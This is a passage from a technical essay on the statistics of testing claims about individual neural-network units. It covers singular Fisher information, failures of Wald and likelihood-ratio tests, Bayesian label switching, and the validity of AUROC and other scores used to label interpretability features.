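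$$I(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f_\theta(x)\,\nabla f_\theta(x)^{\top}\big]$$

where $\nabla f_\theta(x)$ lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter. Suppose we can move $\theta$ in some direction $v$ without changing the function. Then $v\cdot\nabla f_\theta(x)=0$ for every $x$, so $v^{\top}I(\theta)v=0$. The data contain no information about movement in that direction, and the matrix is singular, meaning that it has no inverse. Classical standard errors come from that inverse.

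In the one-unit example, with $t=\tanh(wx)$,

$$I(a,w)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\begin{pmatrix}t^2 & a\,x\,t(1-t^2)\\ a\,x\,t(1-t^2) & a^2x^2(1-t^2)^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

When $a=0$, every entry involving $w$ is zero. When $w=0$, $t$ is zero and so is every entry involving $a$. The matrix is therefore singular everywhere on the cross.

Duplicate units lose more information than this. If units 1 and 2 are copies, we can shift outgoing weight between them and also move their incoming weights apart, the first by $\delta/a_1$ and the second by $-\delta/a_2$. The first-order effects cancel, so for small $\delta$ the function changes only in proportion to $\delta^2$. With $n$ observations, we can typically estimate the function to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and therefore the separation between the copies only to within about $1/n^{1/4}$. For 10,000 observations, these errors are about 0.01 for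 the function and 0.1 for the separation. Halving the error in the separation takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary coefficient.

### What goes wrong with the two usual statistics

The Wald statistic is the squared estimate divided by its estimated variance. In a regular model, the estimates are approximately normal around a single true setting, which gives the statistic a chi-square distribution. But if $a=0$ in the one-unit example, there is no single true $w$, so $\hat w$ stays random however much data we collect. The standard error of $\hat a$ depends on $\hat w$, so it stays random too. The software may still print a p-value without a warning, because noise nearly always moves the fitted weights slightly off the cross, and the matrix has an inverse there.

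Near-copies cause a different error, familiar from regression with correlated variables. Suppose two units each have an outgoing weight of 1, and each weight would have a standard error of 0.1 if their activations were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.999, each standard error is about 22 times as large, even with the incoming weights held fixed. Each weight is then less than half a standard error from zero, so neither is significant. Their sum, 2, still has a standard error of about 0.1. Removing every non-significant unit would therefore delete both copies and lose a combined effect 20 standard errors from zero.

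The likelihood-ratio statistic compares the best fit with $m$ units to the best fit with $m-1$. With Gaussian noise of known variance, it is the reduction in the sum of squared errors divided by $\sigma^2$. Suppose again that the truth is zero and a single unit $a\tanh(w\cdot x)$ is surplus, but with many inputs. If we fix $w$ and fit only $a$, the statistic is

$$Z(w)^2=\frac{\big(\sum_i\varepsilon_i\tanh(w\cdot x_i)\big)^2}{\sigma^2\sum_i\tanh(w\cdot x_i)^2}$$

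which has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. It exceeds 3.84 with probability 5 per cent. But fitting the network means choosing the $w$ that makes this quantity as large as possible. If there were only ten choices of $w$ and their $Z$ values were independent, the largest would exceed 3.84 about 40 per cent of the time.

The input weights $w$ can take infinitely many values. When $w$ is small, $\tanh(w\cdot x)$ is almost equal to $w\cdot x$, so a single surplus unit can approximate any small linear function of the inputs. With 100 inputs, it therefore fits noise at least as well as a linear regression with 100 coefficients, and the test statistic averages at least 100. A researcher who counts $a_k=0$ as one restriction and uses the threshold of 3.84 will almost always find a useless unit significant.

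### The limit that replaces chi-square

For large samples, the general answer is that the statistic behaves like the largest value of a squared random function. Rynkiewicz (2013), in *Asymptotics for Regression Models Under Loss of Identifiability*, proves this by separating the size of an error from its shape. For any candidate function $f$, the shape is

$$d_f(x)=\frac{f(x)-f_0(x)}{\lVert f-f_0\rVert}$$

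where the denominator is the root-mean-square difference between the two functions. The amount by which $f$ can reduce the squared error depends on how well its shape happens to line up with the noise. Let $D$ be the set of shapes that remain possible as $f$ approaches $f_0$. Then, as $n$ grows,

$$\sum_i\big(y_i-f_0(x_i)\big)^2-\sum_i\big(y_i-\hat f(x_i)\big)^2\;\to\;\sigma^2\sup_{d\in D}W(d)^2$$

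in distribution, where $\hat f$ is the best-fitting network. $W$ is a Gaussian process, which here means that each shape $d$ has a standard normal value $W(d)$ and that similar shapes have similar values. The supremum is the largest value over all the shapes.

The classical result is the special case of a regular model with $r$ parameters, where $D$ consists of all the unit-length combinations of $r$ fixed functions and the supremum has a chi-square distribution with $r$ degrees of freedom. When there are surplus units, $D$ also contains the activations $\tanh(w\cdot x+b)$ for every permitted $w$ and $b$, because a new unit could be added with any of these weights and biases. It also contains second derivatives of the existing activations, which arise when an existing unit is split into copies with slightly different weights.

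A finite limit requires bounded weights, so Rynkiewicz assumes that the weights lie in a closed ball with some exact representation of $f_0$ in its interior. Outgoing weights are assumed to be nonnegative, which removes the sign symmetry. The inputs must have finite fourth moments, and the activation function must be bounded with bounded first and second derivatives. The activations and their derivatives must be linearly independent, which holds for tanh unless the inputs are degenerate. The noise need not be Gaussian, but its variance must be constant. The theorem does not cover ReLU, which is unbounded and has a corner.

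Kenji Fukumizu showed in 2003 that without a bound on the weights, the likelihood-ratio statistic can grow at least as fast as $\log n$ when the network has at least two surplus units. With very large incoming weights, a tanh unit is practically a step function, and two opposite steps make a bump narrow enough to contain a single observation. Maximizing the likelihood places the bump on the observation with the largest noise, which the network then fits perfectly. The largest of 1,000 squared Gaussian noise terms is typically about $12\sigma^2$, and the largest of a million about $25\sigma^2$, so the statistic keeps growing with $n$. Bounding the weights sets a minimum width for the bumps, but it also makes the limiting distribution depend on the bound, which the researcher chooses.

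There can be no general table of critical values, because the set $D$ depends on the bound, the distribution of the inputs and the unknown weights of the true network. In practice, a fitted smaller network has to replace the true function, so the statistic becomes a difference between two such suprema. A researcher could try to simulate the statistic for each problem, but would have to fit both networks globally many times.

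The theory is more useful for choosing the number of units. Rynkiewicz (2018), in *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models*, assumes Gaussian noise of known variance, inputs with finite sixth moments, and bounded weights. Each unit's incoming and outgoing weights must also be bounded away from zero, so a surplus unit has to be a copy of another unit. The statistic then has a finite limit again, so any penalty per unit that grows without bound, but more slowly than $n$, eventually exceeds the improvement in fit that a surplus unit gains from noise. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), with a penalty of $\tfrac12\log n$ per parameter, meets this condition and selects the true number of units with probability approaching 1.

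This result assumes that a true number of units exists and is below a maximum fixed in advance. That may be reasonable in a simulation, but I don't expect a small tanh network to be exactly right for photographs or text. If no finite network is exactly right, larger datasets will keep justifying more units, and the null hypothesis that a unit is unnecessary is strictly false for every unit.

### Drawing the hidden weights at random

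Most of the trouble comes from searching over $w$, and a test can avoid the search by fixing the weights in advance. In 1993 the econometricians Tae-Hwy Lee, Halbert White and Clive Granger proposed such a test for whether a linear model has missed some nonlinearity. The researcher fits the linear model and keeps its residuals, the differences between the observed and predicted values. The researcher then draws incoming weights for several hidden units at random, without looking at $y$, and checks whether the units' activations are correlated with the residuals. If the linear model is correct, no function of the inputs can predict the residuals, so the correlations are zero apart from noise. Because the hidden weights are fixed before the test, the statistic has an ordinary chi-square distribution in large samples. Random units often have similar activations, so the test uses a few principal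 components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the activations that capture most of their variation.

Drawing the hidden unit's weights at random reduces the test's power, because a random unit may have little correlation with the nonlinearity in the data. The result can also change from one draw to the next. Someone who redraws the weights until the p-value is small is searching over weights again, and needs to correct for the number of draws.

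A rejection means that the linear model misses something that hidden units could help to capture. It is not evidence about any particular trained unit, because the test uses random units that are not meant to be kept. A failure to reject does not show that a trained unit is useless either, since training might have found a direction that the random draws missed.

We can adapt the same idea to a trained unit by splitting the data. We train the network on one half, then freeze all of its incoming weights. On the other half, the activation of unit 37 is another measured variable, and an ordinary regression test (with standard errors that allow for unequal noise) can test whether it improves a linear prediction of $y$ from the other units' activations. This is a valid test of what unit 37 adds to those other units, but it does not show whether $f_0$ needs $m$ units. If unit 38 is an exact copy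 of unit 37, the regression cannot assign the two units separate coefficients.

### Wald tests in small networks

Classical tests work if the network has no surplus units. Rynkiewicz (2008), in *Testing the number of parameters of multidimensional MLP*, considers the hypothesis that some weights are zero in a network with several outputs and the correct number of hidden units. With the usual squared error, the test statistic converges to a weighted sum of chi-square variables, with coefficients that depend on the unknown covariance of the noise. Using the logarithm of the determinant of the error covariance matrix instead gives an ordinary chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom for each weight set to zero. Rynkiewicz concedes that knowing the number of hidden units is a very restrictive assumption, and warns that the test can behave very badly when there are too many.

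McInerney and Burke (2026), in *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks*, tested the limits of this approach on data simulated from networks with six inputs and two, four or six hidden units. Either five or three of the inputs affected the output. For each scenario they simulated 1,000 datasets and fitted a network of the same size to each, using ten random starts. They then used a Wald test of whether all the weights leaving a given input were zero. This hypothesis is about an input, so renumbering the hidden units does not affect it. The table gives the percentage of datasets in which the test wrongly found an irrelevant input significant at the 5 per cent level.

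| Hidden units | Inputs with an effect | 500 observations | 1,000 observations | 2,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 5 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 48.9 | 32.0 | 29.9 |

The test works well in every row but the last. McInerney and Burke attribute the failure to having more hidden units than active inputs, but the network with four units and three active inputs has acceptable error rates. The fitted networks were no larger than the true ones, so the test can fail even when no extra unit has been added. Six units that depend on only three inputs may be too similar to distinguish with 2,000 observations.

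All of these fits used a small ridge penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights to the training loss. Without the penalty, the estimated covariance matrix in the last scenario was usable in only 30 to 46 per cent of datasets, and increasing the sample from 100 to 5,000 observations did not help. With $\lambda=0.01$, the matrix was usable in at least 96 per cent of datasets, but the p-values were still incorrect, as the last row shows.

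One reason may lie in the formula for the standard errors. In a direction where the data supply information $e$, the penalised estimate has an estimated variance of $e/(e+2\lambda)^2$. If $e$ is 0.0001, the variance would be 10,000 without the penalty but is only about 0.25 with it. As $e$ approaches zero, so does the estimated variance. The penalty keeps the weights from varying much in directions where the data supply almost no information, so the formula gives small standard errors even though the data barely determine the weights in those directions.

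McInerney and Burke recommend a small ridge penalty and a hidden layer no larger than the input layer. They applied the method to the medical expenses of 1,338 insured people, where cross-validation (repeatedly fitting the model to part of the data and testing it on the rest) showed no gain beyond two hidden units. They also fitted networks with two to five hidden units, and none had more than three units with both a significant incoming weight and a significant outgoing one. This is consistent with a small network being enough, but they did not test whole hidden units directly. The p-values also don't account for the network size having been chosen using the same data.

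Tests of single weights are also hard to interpret on real data. To compare fits across simulations, McInerney and Burke reordered the hidden units and flipped their signs to match the true network. Real data has no true network to match, so "the weight from input 2 to hidden unit 1" has no fixed meaning from one fit to the next. Even in the simulations, these tests were much less powerful than the tests of whole inputs.

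### Testing functions instead of weights

Another remedy is to state the null hypothesis as an equality between two functions, because whether they are equal does not depend on the weights used to write them down. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses models of the form $g(Bx)$. Each row of the matrix $B$ defines a weighted combination of the inputs, and $g$ is a deep network applied to these combinations. Penalties during training remove rows, columns and network weights that contribute little.

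To test one combination, they ask whether $g$ could do equally well without it. They split the data in two and, on each half, fit one model with the combination and one without. The statistic is the average difference between the predictions of the model without it from one half and the model with it from the other. If the null hypothesis is true, this statistic, suitably scaled, is approximately normal in large samples. In a simulation, the test rejected a true null hypothesis 3.1 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level. With 4,000 observations, its power was above 90 per cent for eight of ten combinations and about 10 per cent for the other two, which had little effect on the function. Increasing the sample to 10,000 substantially improved the power for those two.

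The theory behind the test assumes that training finds the right numbers of combinations and input variables, and a network of minimal size, with probability approaching 1. For this to happen, every real effect has to exceed a threshold, so weak effects fall outside the guarantee. In other words, the penalties must already have removed the redundancy before the test begins. (The networks also use powers of relu, because the proofs need derivatives.)

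The test also applies only to the linear combinations that $B$ computes, not to the individual hidden units inside $g$. Because $B$ is a linear stage, it has the rotation problem, so Tan and colleagues impose a convention on it, which includes giving each row unit length. The combinations they test therefore depend partly on that convention.

### What a posterior says about unit 37

A Bayesian analysis does not need an invertible information matrix. It multiplies the prior (the probability distribution over the weights before seeing the data) by the likelihood to get the posterior (the distribution after seeing the data). An analyst might hope to use the posterior for unit 37 instead of a test.

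Most priors are exchangeable, meaning that swapping two units in a layer leaves the prior probability unchanged. Swapping them also leaves the network's function, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so it is unchanged too. The weights of unit 37 therefore have the same posterior as the weights of any other unit in the layer.

Suppose the data leave no doubt that the network needs two units, with outgoing weights of 3 and −3. Either unit could have either weight, so the posterior for unit 1 gives each value a probability of one half. Its mean is zero and its 95 per cent interval runs from −3 to 3, so unit 1 looks as if it may do nothing, although the network needs both units. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, derives the general result for a ReLU network with one hidden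 layer and the correct number of units. With unlimited data, the posterior becomes an equal mixture of all the orderings of one set of weights. Every unit then has the same covariance matrix, which measures only how much the units differ from one another.

Simulation can hide this. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard way to compute a posterior, takes a long random walk through the weights and visits each region in proportion to its probability. Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, explain that the symmetries create many equally likely peaks and that a walk can become trapped near one of them. The walk can fail to converge in a practical amount of time even for networks with fewer than a hundred parameters. Unit 37 can then seem to have a posterior of its own, but only because the walk stayed near one ordering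 of the units. The predictions can still be accurate, since every ordering computes the same function.

The same problem occurs in mixture models, where statisticians call it label switching. Constraints such as sorting the units by outgoing weight can remove it, but two units with similar weights may then swap order from one sample to the next. It is safer to use the posterior for statements that don't depend on how the units are numbered, such as the probability that some unit in the layer has a response to dogs that exceeds a stated threshold.

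Surplus units add uncertainty that no amount of data removes. Rügamer shows that if the network has more units than it needs, each necessary unit can be divided among several copies. Copy $m$ has incoming and outgoing weights $\sqrt{c_m}$ times those of the original, so it contributes a share $c_m$ of the original's output. The ridge penalty rules out extreme splits, such as shares of 51 and −50, because these need larger weights. But all non-negative shares that add up to 1 give the same output and the same penalty, so a copy's share could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

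These results are for weights that minimise the penalty, and minimising it removes the freedom to rescale units. A Gaussian prior of fixed width corresponds to the ridge penalty but does not restrict the weights to that minimum, so a full posterior would be even more spread out. Uncertainty about the function can nevertheless shrink to zero, so narrow prediction intervals are not evidence that the data determine what any one unit does.

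### Which claims about a finished network are unaffected

These failures arise when we treat weights as estimates of something unknown. A finished network's weights are known, so a response claim about one of its units needs no Fisher information. To estimate $\Delta_{37}$, the difference in average activation between pictures with and without dogs, we can record the unit on new pictures and use the ordinary standard error

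$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{s_0^2}{n_0}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations of its activation in the two groups and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of pictures. If unit 38 is an exact copy, it has the same $\Delta$, and nothing in the calculation breaks down.

Dependence claims also remain valid when units are redundant, because they describe the finished network, whose weights are fixed. If two copies of a unit have outgoing weights of $a/3$ and $2a/3$, ablating the first removes a third of their joint contribution on every input, even though the data could never have determined that split. A sample of inputs is enough to estimate the average effect. An information claim is also still either true or false, but testing it requires methods that can handle strongly correlated activations.

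The failures affect any claim that the network needed this particular unit to fit the training data. Testing unit 37 on a million new pictures can show very precisely that it responds to dogs, but not whether a network with one fewer unit would have fitted the training data just as well.

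## Testing what a unit responds to

To test a response claim about a trained network, a researcher collects a sample of inputs, called a probing set, records the unit's activation on each input, and notes which inputs contain the concept. The difficulties come from the score, the way the researcher picked the concept, and the inputs themselves.

### The rank test and AUROC

Suppose unit 37 has activations of 5 and 3 on two dog pictures, and of 4, 1 and 0 on three other pictures. There are six ways to pair a dog picture with one of the others, and in five of them the dog picture has the higher activation. The share, 5/6 or 0.83, is the AUROC. With $n_1$ dog pictures and $n_0$ others, it is

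$$A=\frac{1}{n_1n_0}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{dogs}}\;\sum_{x'\in\,\text{others}}\Big(\mathbf{1}[h(x)>h(x')]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)=h(x')]\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. (The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the share of dog pictures above a threshold against the share of others above it, as the threshold moves.) An AUROC of 1 means that every dog picture outranks every other picture, and 0.5 means that there is no tendency either way.

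The Mann–Whitney statistic is the number of winning pairs, five in this example, so the AUROC is the same statistic divided by $n_1n_0$. Cliff's delta is $2A-1$. Rescaling a unit leaves the AUROC unchanged, just as it does these two statistics. If the unit's activation is unrelated to dogs and there are no ties, $A$ varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1n_0}}.$$

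With 50 dog pictures and 950 others, this is 0.042. Adding another 49,000 pictures without dogs only lowers it to 0.041, because the rarer group limits the precision.

Ties matter for sparse autoencoder latents, which are zero on most inputs. A latent that is active on 60 per cent of dog pictures and on nothing else has an AUROC of 0.8, because the remaining 40 per cent tie with the non-dog pictures at zero. The test can also miss a real response. If a unit's activations on half the dog pictures are higher than on any non-dog picture, and its activations on the other half are lower than on any non-dog picture, its AUROC is 0.5.

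Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, based their labelling method, INVERT, on this test. For each unit, INVERT searches for the concept or combination of concepts, such as "dog OR llama", with the highest AUROC. They probed units with the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection, which has 50 pictures in each of 1,000 classes, and added 473 broader categories. An older method, Network Dissection, measures how far the region where a unit is active overlaps with hand-drawn outlines of objects. Its overlap scores are often small, and it doesn't test whether they could be due to chance. With INVERT, a deliberately poor label for one unit had a p-value of 0.35, while the method's own labels for that unit had p-values below 0.005.

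Bykov and colleagues also tried INVERT and Network Dissection on output units, where the right label is the class that the unit was trained to recognise. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found the right class for 73 to 87 per cent of the units and Network Dissection for about 19 per cent. Output units are an easy case, though, because each was trained to recognise a single concept. For hidden units, the best label depends on how broad the search requires a concept to be. One unit scored 0.96 for "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covers 0.3 per cent of the pictures. When the search had to find a concept covering at least 1 per cent, the best score fell to 0.82, for a formula about public transport and motor vehicles.

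### How far a score can be from its true value

A score computed on a probing set estimates the score over the whole population of inputs. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound the error when someone searches a list of concepts for the best match. They assume a finite list and inputs drawn independently from the population.

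The simplest score is accuracy. The researcher calls a unit active when its activation is above some threshold, and counts how often "active" coincides with "concept present". Hoeffding's inequality states that an average of $n$ independent zeros and ones misses its true value by more than $r$ with probability at most $2e^{-2nr^2}$. With $|C|$ concepts, the probability that any of the estimates misses by that much is at most $|C|$ times as large. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $r$ gives

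$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and 95 per cent confidence ($\delta=0.05$), the logarithm is 10.6 and $r$ is 0.023. For a single concept $r$ would be 0.014, so searching through a thousand adds only about 0.009. The bound covers all the concepts at once, so it also covers the one with the highest measured accuracy. That concept's true accuracy is therefore within 0.046 of the best true accuracy in the list.

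For AUROC the bound also depends on $\rho$, the share of inputs that contain the concept:

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}.$$

If one picture in 1,000 contains the concept, the same calculation gives a bound of 0.73. Even a measured AUROC of 1 would then guarantee only that the true AUROC is at least 0.27, which is useless. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 2.1 million pictures.

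The bound is pessimistic. With ten concept pictures among 10,000, the standard error for an unrelated unit is about 0.09, which is large but not hopeless. There is also a cheap way out, because the true AUROC does not depend on how common the concept is. A researcher can deliberately collect 1,000 pictures with the concept and 1,000 without, and the bound falls to 0.10. (The negatives still have to be a fair sample of whatever population of negatives the claim is about.)

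### A precise estimate of the wrong quantity

Given these bounds, accuracy may look like the better score. An example that Yan and colleagues use in their simulations shows why it often isn't. Out of 10,000 pictures, 10 contain a rare concept and the unit is active on 500. The expected counts are:

| | Concept absent | Concept present |
|---|---|---|
| Unit inactive | 9,499 | 1 |
| Unit active | 491 | 9 |

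The next table gives five scores for this unit, with the error bound for a search through 1,000 concepts.

| Score | What it measures | Value | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of pictures where "active" matches "present" | 0.95 | 0.023 |
| Recall | Share of concept pictures that activate the unit | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Precision | Share of activating pictures that contain the concept | 0.018 | 0.10 |
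| Intersection over union (IoU) | Pictures with both, divided by pictures with either | 0.018 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | Chance that a concept picture outranks another | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The accuracy estimate has the narrowest margin of error but is the least useful, because a unit that was never active would have an even higher accuracy, 0.999. The precision estimate has a wider margin, but it still shows that at most about 12 per cent of the pictures that activate this unit contain the concept, which anyone who wants to use the unit as a detector needs to know. Either recall or AUROC can show whether the concept tends to activate the unit, and both are high.

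*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests whether 18 scores fall, as they should, when the explanation of a unit is too specific or too general. Both tests start from a unit whose correct concept is known. The first randomly deletes half of the concept's labels to imitate an explanation that is too specific, and the second adds extra labels to imitate one that is too general. Only five scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve.

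AUROC failed, and a small calculation shows how. Take a perfect detector of a concept that appears in 10 of 10,000 pictures, and delete five of the ten labels. The five unlabelled pictures now count as negatives and tie with the labelled ones, but they are only five negatives among 9,995. The AUROC falls from 1 to 0.9997, whereas the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. (Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity, so their "recall" is what the table above calls precision, and the reverse.)

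Sparse autoencoder latents can also score well on one test and poorly on another. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested latents on newly generated text that resembled passages known to activate them. Eight latents scored above 0.9 on a standard automated test of their labels, but the new text never activated them. Three of the eight may have failed to activate because the generated passages began with the words that should have activated them.

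A label can also pass every check without identifying a single unit. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports that 101 latents in a hand-annotated collection, or 14 per cent, were labelled "plural nouns". The annotators' notes distinguish some of these, for instance as plural nouns in algebra or in scientific writing. The claim that a latent responds to plural nouns may be true of all 101, so "the plural-noun latent" does not specify which one is meant.

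### Bootstrap concept sets

Error bounds apply to scores, but a published label is usually a single word, and a different sample of pictures might have produced a different word. Yan and colleagues ran one labelling method on growing samples of ImageNet pictures. Its label for one unit was "merchandising" with 100 pictures, "slogan" with 1,000, and "signage" with both 10,000 and 50,000.

They measure this instability with the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing inputs from the existing probing set with replacement. They label the unit on each of 100 such resamples, then add concepts to a set, most frequent first, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 labels. If the unit gets the same label in at least 95 resamples, the set contains only that concept.

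On the image classifier ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave a unit its most frequent label in 79 per cent of resamples on average, and it took 2.1 concepts to cover 90 per cent of the resamples. For CLIP-Dissect, which finds labels with a separate model that matches pictures to text, the figures were 67 per cent and 3.1 concepts. But on another classifier, ConvNeXt, Network Dissection was less stable than CLIP-Dissect, and gave the most frequent label in only 28 per cent of resamples.

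Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept, $c^*$. They assume that $c^*$ is in the candidate list and that its true score is higher than every other candidate's by a margin $\Delta$. They derive the probability $p$ that labelling goes wrong on one sample, which depends on $\Delta$, and then treat the 100 resamples as independent trials.

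The margin assumption is hard to satisfy. When the score is accuracy and there are 1,000 concepts and 10,000 inputs, keeping $p$ at 5 per cent requires a $\Delta$ of 0.046. But if two concepts each appear in one picture in 1,000, their accuracies cannot differ by more than 0.002, whatever the unit does, so the assumption fails for fine-grained concepts like these. Near-synonyms such as "dog" and "puppy" are a problem with any score.

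The independence assumption is wrong, because all the resamples come from one probing set. If every dog in that set is standing on grass, "grass" may be the top label in nearly every resample. Drawing 10,000 resamples instead of 100 would push the bound towards certainty without adding any new pictures. So a concept set describes well how much a label depends on which inputs the researcher happened to draw, but its 95 per cent is not a confidence level. The formula in the theorem also differs from the one at the end of its proof, with $p$ and $1-p$ swapped.

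### A test for selectivity

AUROC compares inputs for one unit and one concept. Finding a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to one concept and nothing else, also requires comparing concepts with each other. *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, by Ricardo Knauer and Erik Rodner, proposes a test that does this and applies it to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. The inputs were records of emergency patients, and the concepts were their top-level diagnosis codes.

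The procedure begins with the mutual information between each unit's activation and each diagnosis, which is zero when the two are independent. For unit $i$ and diagnosis $j$, let $q_{ij}$ be the share of all units whose mutual information with $j$ is at least as high. The surprisal is $s_{ij}=-\log q_{ij}$. With 2,304 units, it is 7.74 for the most informative unit and about 0.7 for a middling one. Selectivity is the share of a unit's total surprisal that comes from one diagnosis:

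$$S_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}s_{ic}}.$$

If a unit's surprisals for the $C$ diagnoses are independent and have the same distribution, the probability of a selectivity of at least $S$ is $(1-S)^{C-1}$. Knauer and Rodner multiply this probability by $2NC$ to correct for searching over all $N$ units and $C$ diagnoses, with the 2 accounting for testing surprisal as well. The surprisal test can never give a significant result on its own, because its smallest possible p-value is $1/N$, which becomes $2C$ after the correction and is therefore above 1.

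Knauer and Rodner ran the test on four prediction tasks. When TabPFN predicted transfer to intensive care, the best unit had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations, with a corrected p-value of 0.000002. When it predicted admission to hospital, another unit had a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents, with a p-value of 0.006. In the other two tasks, the best unit's selectivity was not significant. They conclude that some units are moderately selective but none is a grandmother cell. They acknowledge that the test ignores dependence between layers and between diagnoses.

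That dependence can distort the test in both directions. Suppose 300 of the 2,304 units are identical and detect one diagnosis perfectly. They all tie for first place, so each has a surprisal of only 2.0. If their surprisals for 19 other diagnoses average 1, their selectivity is about 0.1, and the p-value is 0.14 even before any correction. The test can therefore miss a perfect detector in a highly redundant layer. Near-copies are likely in successive layers of TabPFN because it is a transformer, in which each layer adds its result to the previous layer's.

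False positives are a bigger worry. Suppose 19 of 20 diagnoses rank the units in the same order, because some units vary more with illness in general, and the twentieth is so rare that its ranking is random. A unit near the bottom of the common ranking has tiny surprisals for 19 diagnoses, so a high rank on the twentieth by chance can make up most of its total. In this extreme case, about 2 per cent of units (44) would reach a selectivity of 0.73 by chance, and the test would give each of them a corrected p-value of about 0.000001. Congenital malformations and transport accidents are probably among the rarer diagnoses in an emergency department, so the two significant results may be partly due to this effect. A safer test would shuffle whole rows of diagnoses among the patients, which preserves the correlations among units and among diagnoses.

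### Naming and testing on the same inputs

INVERT picks the best of 1,473 concepts and then computes the p-value on the same pictures. The 1,000 ImageNet classes don't overlap, so their AUROCs are nearly independent. If a unit responds to nothing, the chance that at least one class has a p-value below 0.005 is therefore over 99 per cent, and the winning class would typically have an AUROC of about 0.63. A p-value below 0.005 is no evidence for a label chosen this way. Many of INVERT's labels are still safe from this problem, since an AUROC of 0.96 for a concept with about 150 pictures is about 19 standard errors above 0.5.

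If the list of concepts is fixed in advance, multiplying the p-value by the number of concepts is enough to correct for choosing among them. With 1,473 concepts, a class of 50 pictures then needs an AUROC of about 0.67 to be significant. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the concept on one half of the data and test it on the other. This lowers the threshold to 0.61, even though only 25 pictures of the class remain for the test, but choosing the concept from only half the data is less reliable.

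Free-text labels don't come from a list whose entries can be counted, so the only practical remedy is to test them on fresh data. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend that the inputs used to evaluate an explanation never overlap with those used to write it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) follows this rule for sparse autoencoder latents. One language model writes a label from some of the passages that activate a latent, and the scoring step then uses the label to predict activations on different passages.

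Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, create their own test inputs. They form a hypothesis from the pictures that most activate a unit, then use an image generator to make pictures of the hypothesised concept. Their score, the activation rate, is the share of generated pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of the probing set does. For one unit, the labels "curly dense coat" and "small round beards" both looked plausible, but their activation rates were 0.98 and 0.26. Ordinary photographs would have a rate of 0.01, so a test against chance would probably have accepted both labels.

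On ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues' labels had an average activation rate of 86 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this gap comes from another selection effect. They discard hypotheses that score below the initial average and then recompute the average over the rest, which would raise it even if no label were any better. Without this verification step their average was 73 per cent, which is the fairer number to compare with 58. Testing the surviving labels on a new batch of generated pictures would remove the bias.

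The activation rate is a form of recall, so it cannot reveal that a label is too narrow. If a unit responds to all animals but is labelled "dog", pictures of dogs will still activate it reliably. Generated pictures are also a different population from real ones. When Ji and colleagues repeated the procedure on a network trained on satellite images, which the generator imitates poorly, the average rate was 75 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for a network trained on ordinary scenes.

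### When the inputs change

Splitting a dataset guards against chance, but both halves share the dataset's peculiarities. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences from several datasets that most strongly activate units in BERT's final layer. For unit 221, each dataset on its own suggested a clear but different label. The top sentences from a collection of online questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described historical events. Those from novels were about people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

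The same thing happened with other units. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80 per cent of the 25 sets of top-ten sentences they examined, compared with 14 per cent of randomly drawn sets. But each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four text collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space, where the collections occupy separate regions and similar sentences lie close together within each region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, and which cluster lies furthest out depends on the collection.

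They also divided each collection into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of unit–word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent showed a trend in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce across four collections, so some responses generalise, but a researcher with only one collection cannot tell which.

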